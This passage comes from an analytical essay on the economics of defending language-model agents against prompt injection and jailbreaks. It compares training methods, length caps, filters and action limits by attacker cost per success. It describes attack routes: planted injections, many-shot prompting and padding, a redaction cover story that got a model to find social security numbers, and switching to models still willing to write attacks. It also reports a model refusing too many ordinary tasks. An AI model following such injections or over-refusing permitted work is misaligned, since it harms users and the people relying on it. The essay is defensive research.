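Some related studies cover parts of this problem. Shah and colleagues calculated the best prompt length for an attacker with a fixed budget, but did not include a defender who can respond. Han and Zhu (2025), in *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, model an attacker who searches for working prompts while the language model accepts, rejects or redirects each one. Their game covers moves within a conversation, not how much to spend on security. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety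 via Strategic Resource Allocation* (2026) proposes games in which a defender spreads limited resources over several targets. The defender varies the protection at random so that the attacker does not know which target is uncovered.

In *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, Choi (2026) extends Gordon and Loeb's model to a firm that decides both how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on security. Wider deployment makes a breach more likely and more damaging. Choi also assumes that firms give more capable systems broader access and permissions, without good enough controls to contain the damage.

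Under these conditions, better AI can lead a firm to use less of it. With invented values in Choi's profit formula (4 for the severity of losses and 5 for the firm's readiness to use AI), the best level of deployment falls from 3 to 2 as capability rises from 1 to 4, and returns to 3 only when capability reaches 9. The effect disappears if the firm can limit a more capable system's access to what each task requires. A longer window could have a similar effect if firms used it to give agents more confidential data, but Choi's model does not include context length or an attacker who reacts.

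Researchers could estimate *r* and *c* by running experiments at several context lengths. The attacker's gain *v* would be harder to measure, because it depends on what the attacker wants and can differ by orders of magnitude between a prankster and a spy.

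## Where spending on the model itself changes the attacker's choice

An attacker who wants money keeps going as long as the expected gain from a success exceeds the cost per success. Training a model to resist attacks can raise that cost, but this deters only attackers whose expected gain lies between the old cost and the new one. Attackers who expect to gain more than the new cost still profit, and attacking was already unprofitable for those who expected to gain less than the old cost.

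SecPO, the training method against buried injections, raised the average cost of a successful search to $34.90, from $5.92 with the older MetaSecAlign. That increase would deter an attacker who expects to gain $20, but not one who expects $5,000. Gains of about $20 are typical of petty abuse, such as talking a customer service agent into a refund. Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, tested 100 scripts for winning such concessions and found airline support the easiest to exploit.

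However, an attacker deciding whether to start doesn't know which searches will succeed, so the cost of failed searches counts too.

| How the cost per success is counted | MetaSecAlign | SecPO | Basis |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Successful searches only | $5.92 | $34.90 | Measured |
| All searches, with failures running to 800 queries | $18 | $1,300 | Derived |
| All searches, each stopped at the median length of a successful one | $7 | $290 | Derived |

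The derived figures assume that a query costs as much in a failed search as in a successful one. A $500 theft from a SecPO-trained agent would be profitable if only the cost of successful searches counted, but an attacker who ran every search to the end would lose money. An attacker with many possible targets could drop the difficult ones early and still make about $210 per success. Training can therefore deter more than petty abuse, but mainly among attackers who can't choose their targets. A $50,000 theft would be profitable in all three cases.

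### When attacks with language models pay

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) used the same test to explain why most internet users seem to go unharmed in a given year. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally let an attacker into their bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs costs more than the information is worth.

Language models weaken this protection because they can study each victim cheaply. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, express an attacker's profit as

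value = (profit per exploit × number of people affected) − cost of finding and developing the exploit

Carlini and colleagues tested several attacks that use a language model as a tool. For $270, Claude 3.7 Sonnet examined 200 browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. It reported 54 possible vulnerabilities, of which the team confirmed 19, including three serious ones. In another test, the model operated a bank's website from inside a customer's session and entered a $500 transfer, which used about a million tokens and cost $3. In May 2025, the researchers judged that their attacks were probably still too expensive to be profitable, but they expected falling prices to change that.

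In the bank example, a $500 theft at $3 per try is profitable if more than 0.6% of tries succeed, so the cost of tokens was not the main obstacle. An attacker would also need to run code on the bank's page, which the researchers assumed was already possible, and get past the second confirmation that the real bank requires before paying a new recipient.

Later evidence supports their prediction about prices. A million input tokens cost 10 to 50 cents on Claude Haiku 5.5, though using this price assumes that the model could complete the transfer. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) puts the cost of generating a fraudulent email tailored to a person's social media posts at 0.2 to 0.4 cents. If a successful email earns $300, the attacker breaks even if about one email in 100,000 succeeds.

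Human work can still cost more than the model. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) separates the cost of generating software bug reports from the cost of checking them and assessing their impact. If each of the 54 extension reports took half an hour to check at $100 an hour, checking would cost $2,700, ten times the model's bill, and would raise the cost of each serious vulnerability from $90 to $990. Carlini and colleagues expect the checking cost to nearly disappear once models can check their own findings.

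Refusals added little to the attackers' costs in these experiments. When the team had a model search 83,741 scanned pages for social security numbers, they had to tell it they wanted to redact the numbers. This cover story failed on 1,067 pages, or about 1%. Better training could make such requests less likely to succeed, and a provider can watch for them, but neither affects an attacker who runs an open-weight model.

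### Many-shot prompting and padding

Training against many-shot prompting can either increase the number of shots an attacker needs or stop extra shots from helping. In the first case, the attacker can pay for a longer prompt. Suppose an attack needs 68,000 tokens and training quadruples that. The table shows the input cost per try on Claude Fable 5.2 over 100 tries with the same opening, and compares it with the effect of account bans.

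| Defence | Tokens needed | Cost per try without caching | Cost per try with caching |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 68,000 | $0.54 | $0.02 |
| Training that quadruples the length | 272,000 | $2.18 | $0.08 |
| A ban after every 20 tries | 68,000 | $1.54 | $1.05 |

The costs come from list prices. The fourfold increase, the frequency of bans and the $20 price of a new account are assumptions, as is the need for each new account to store the opening again.

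With caching, the training adds only 6 cents to each try, while the bans add about a dollar. The provider could charge the full input price for cached reads, which would bring the cost of the original attack back to about 54 cents. But honest users whose agents resend a long history would pay 40 times as much for each cached read.

A cap on prompt length can make the training much more effective. If the provider accepts at most 200,000 tokens, the original attack fits but the longer one needed after training doesn't. Neither the cap nor the training alone would have stopped this attack. Without a cap, the developer has to keep raising the length an attack needs as the context window grows.

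A developer doesn't need to cap prompt length if training stops longer prompts from helping the attacker. Ackerman and Panickssery largely achieved this on a small model, within the lengths they trained on. The attacker then has to find another method, and the price of the next cheapest attack limits the benefit to the developer. For example, blocking every many-shot prompt would not affect an attack that uses a single persuasive message, which worked 7.63% of the time on Fable 5.1 in a red-team study. If the message was 2,000 tokens long, the input cost per success would be about 21 cents at Fable 5.2's price.

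Length caps are less useful against harmless padding, because in experiments on small and older models, attacks often worked well with about 1,000 to 10,000 tokens of it. A cap low enough to stop these attacks would rule out many ordinary documents. Training is more likely to help. Lowet and Kurzeja found that constitutional adapters kept working as padding grew, but they measured this on only one small model, and it is unclear whether leading models need this protection.

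### Spreading one search over many victims

If 10,000 agents read a planted text, the one-time search cost of $34.90 comes to about a third of a cent per reader, compared with about a twentieth of a cent with MetaSecAlign. At that scale, the sixfold rise in search cost is almost irrelevant.

Training matters more because it lowers the chance that an agent follows an injection it reads. On DTaP, a benchmark of agent tasks with 1,838 fixed injections, Chen and colleagues measured attack success rates of 45.9% with MetaSecAlign and 7.6% with SecPO. The next table applies those rates to 10,000 readings and assumes the attacker gains $10 each time an agent follows the injection.

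| Defence | Agents that obey | Attacker's gain | Profit after search cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MetaSecAlign | 4,590 | $45,900 | $45,894 |
| SecPO | 760 | $7,600 | $7,565 |
| SecPO, with the text removed after 1,000 readings | 76 | $760 | $725 |

SecPO costs this attacker $38,300 in lost gains and $29 in extra search. Removing the text early takes away another nine tenths of the gain, but the attack is still profitable because four successes at $10 each cover the $34.90 search. If the attacker also had to pay for failed searches, at $1,300 per success, the attack with early removal would lose $540.

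The success rates and the $34.90 are measured, but the number of readers is assumed. The $10 comes from *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026), which estimates that an attacker who plants false news for AI trading agents could earn about $10 per agent by trading ahead of the orders the news causes. Generating the news costs less than a cent and each additional victim adds no cost, but collecting the profit takes capital and access to a broker.

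The least certain assumption is that one injection works on thousands of agents. The searches in the SecPO experiment tuned each injection to a particular user's task, and nobody measured how often those injections worked on other tasks. If they rarely do, the attacker needs many searches, and search cost becomes important again.

Faster repair also lowers the attacker's gain, as in Majumdar and Chavan's model. For a buried injection, repair could mean removing the page that contains it or blocking its wording. Both are probably faster than retraining the language model, although an attacker can reword a blocked injection.

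There is also evidence that search costs can hold back mass attacks. Allodi, Massacci and Williams argue in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* that the high initial cost of developing an exploit makes attackers put off developing new ones. Data on mass attacks against ordinary software supported the model's predictions: attackers mostly used one vulnerability per software version, preferred simple ones and were slow to adopt new ones. A more expensive search could therefore give defenders more time, even if it adds almost nothing to the cost per victim. This effect is less certain when a program can run the search overnight for $35.

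### Rules that training cannot supply

Spending on software usually protects agents against overflow attacks better than spending on the model does. Training can't restore a company's spending limit once a summary has dropped it, but software can reinsert the limit after each compaction. This costs little and worked in Chen's experiments, and it means an attacker who pays to crowd out the limit gains nothing.

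Training still matters when an attacker adds a false rule instead of removing a real one, as with the fake policy updates in the same experiments. The software then has to mark which text is authoritative, and developers have to train the model to follow those marks.

SecPO relies on software to put untrusted text in a separate kind of message, and on training to teach the model not to follow instructions there. Compaction could undermine the method if a summary mixes the user's instructions with text from a web page, since the message type would no longer show which parts to trust. Chen and colleagues do not report a test of SecPO after compaction.

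### Switching to another model

A direct attacker can often choose which model to attack. Timm and colleagues warn that people who fail to get help from one model could look for another.

For a task that any leading model can do, the attacker pays the lowest price, which in tests was $58 for a universal jailbreak on Grok 4.5. If Grok's developer raised that price to $1,000, the attacker would move to Gemini 3.1 Pro at $278, so the cost of an attack would rise by $220 instead of $942. More spending on Claude Fable 5, which was already harder to break, would not change what the attacker pays. If an open-weight model is good enough for the task, the attacker may need only a computer that can run it.

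Spending to make the strongest model harder to break can change which model an attacker chooses when that model's answers are worth more. Suppose an answer from the strongest model is worth $1,000 to an attacker and one from a weaker model is worth $700. If the models cost $100 and $58 to break, the attacker chooses the stronger one and makes $900. If training raises the cost of breaking the stronger model to $500, the attacker switches to the weaker one and makes $642. The attacker makes $258 less and gets a worse answer, but still attacks. Raising the cost from $500 to $5,000 would have no further effect on this attacker. These amounts are invented, but in general the developer can reduce the attacker's profit only to what the next best option offers.

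Someone who plants an injection has to attack whatever model the victim uses. A company that trains its model to ignore injections therefore protects its own customers, even if its competitors' models are weak and attackers turn to those companies' customers instead. The company can also advertise this protection, which gives it a better commercial reason to pay for training against injections than against jailbreaks, where much of the harm may fall on people who aren't its customers.

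The protection may not cover every model within a single product. If an agent passes web pages to a cheaper model for summarizing, an injection in those pages reaches the cheaper model first.

Attackers can also switch the model they use to write injections. Chen and colleagues found that recent Claude, GPT, Gemini and Mercury models refused to help build attacks, while Kimi-K3.1-Pro, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash were still willing. They suggest this difference could help defenders, who could train on attacks from stronger models than attackers can use. But the advantage lasts only while the willing models are clearly weaker. Switching models lets attackers get around a developer's spending on refusals to write injections, but not its spending on resistance to injections in the model they target.

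### The case for training first

The best argument for training first is that filters and permission systems often can't detect how a piece of text would affect the task in progress. In one DTaP case, a user asked an agent to diagnose a patient, and an attacker injected an instruction to give a plausible but wrong diagnosis. A method that discards irrelevant passages would probably keep this instruction, because it concerns the diagnosis. No permission system would block the answer, because the agent is supposed to give a diagnosis. Across 481 cases in which the injection was similarly close to the user's task, attacks succeeded 55.1% of the time with MetaSecAlign and 12.3% with SecPO.

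Training can also protect against attacks that the developer didn't prepare for. Chen and colleagues trained SecPO only on text, then tested it against instructions written on images. None of the attacks worked in up to 1,600 tries, compared with success rates of 77–100% for MetaSecAlign, depending on the attacker's goal.

Filters did much worse in the published results that the paper collects. Attackers who adapted to each of six add-on defences for Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 83–99% of cases, compared with 8.8% for SecPO on Qwen3.6-27B. The comparison is imperfect because the underlying models differ, and attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro without these defences succeeded 100% of the time. Weak training can fail almost as badly as a filter, as with MetaSecAlign, where attacks succeeded 78.8% of the time.

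Training can also be cheap when a developer has many users. Fine-tuning Qwen3.6-27B on the existing SecPO data took 56 processor-hours, which would cost $168 at an assumed $3 an hour. If a leading model cost 100 times as much to train this way, the total would be $16,800. For the same money, a filter priced like Haiku 5.5 could read about 67,000 prompts of 500,000 tokens, or 84 million prompts of 2,000 tokens. A large provider would eventually receive more prompts than either number, and would reach 67,000 long prompts much sooner if its customers used long contexts. The estimate leaves out the costs of staff, testing and generating new attacks, which could easily exceed the cost of processor time.

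### The case for limits first

Those who prioritise system limits can point out that even the best training leaves some attacks open, and that a determined attacker needs only one. In another DTaP case, according to a project's instruction file, the tests required a new helper program with a weak cryptographic function. The SecPO-trained agent wrote and ran the program while completing the user's task. Chen and colleagues themselves recommend several layers of defence, though they note that sandboxes, which isolate an agent from the rest of a computer, have failed too.

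Limits on an agent's actions can stop an attack even if the model doesn't recognize it. The bank's second confirmation would have stopped the $500 transfer however persuasive the prompt was. In the break-even test, such limits reduce the attacker's gain, while training mainly raises the cost per success. The limits also work whichever model the agent runs on.

*Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) examines x402, a protocol through which agents pay for online services per request. Without defences, attackers got back between 17 and 610 times what they spent, depending on the model behind the service. The proposed defences verify each request, charge for hidden reasoning and limit the loss from an interrupted answer to a tenth of a cent. The study projects that together they would bring the return below the attacker's spending for every model tested, without any change to the models.

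Which defence to fund first depends on how a successful attack does its damage. When the damage comes from an action, such as a payment or a deletion, a limit on that action is usually the better start, because it caps the loss from attacks that nobody has discovered yet. When the damage is in the answer itself, as with weapon instructions or a false diagnosis, there may be no action to block, so the defence has to rely more on training the model and on filters that check the answer. This judgement rests on how the defences work, since no experiment has compared equal spending on action limits and on training.

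For direct attacks, Timm and colleagues recommend adding independent checks on the prompt, the model's reasoning and its answer. Their results also suggest that a developer could use inexpensive automated tests to find the weakest field before paying for expert work. On Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, an expert's attacks worked best in mostly the same fields as random combinations of techniques, with a correlation of 0.93.

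### What protection costs honest users

Each defence also takes something from people who aren't attacking anyone.

| Defence | Effect on honest users | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Six add-on defences for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Completed 58–76% of ordinary tasks, compared with 74% without a defence | Measured |
| Constitutional adapters | Refused 10 to 18 percentage points more harmless requests | Measured |
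| Payment checks for x402 | 2.8% loss of benefit | Derived from measured delays |
| Cap of 100,000 tokens | No single prompt longer than about 150 pages | Derived |

A model that resists injections well can also refuse too often. Claude Opus 5.0 followed 2.2% of the DTaP injections, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5.5. But on AgentDyn, a set of 60 ordinary tasks in which the agent must adjust its plan to what it reads, Opus completed 70% and GPT-5.5 83%. Chen and colleagues inspected the results and concluded that excessive refusals explained much of Opus's lower score.

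Even a small increase in wrong refusals can be expensive because attacks are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is hostile and each wrong refusal costs an honest user 10 cents in lost time. A defence that wrongly refuses an additional 1% of requests then costs honest users about $10 for each hostile request, whether or not it stops the attack. That may be worth paying to prevent a large theft, but not to prevent a $5 refund. The frequency of attacks and the cost of a refusal are assumed here, and a provider would have to measure both for its own service.

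How much a length cap affects users depends on what they use the service for. A shop's customer service assistant rarely needs more than a few thousand tokens, so a cap would stop most many-shot prompts with almost no effect on customers. A law firm that checks 400-page contracts would have to split each one into at least three parts, and the model could miss a conflict between clauses in different parts. For that firm, training that keeps the model robust at long lengths is worth paying more for.
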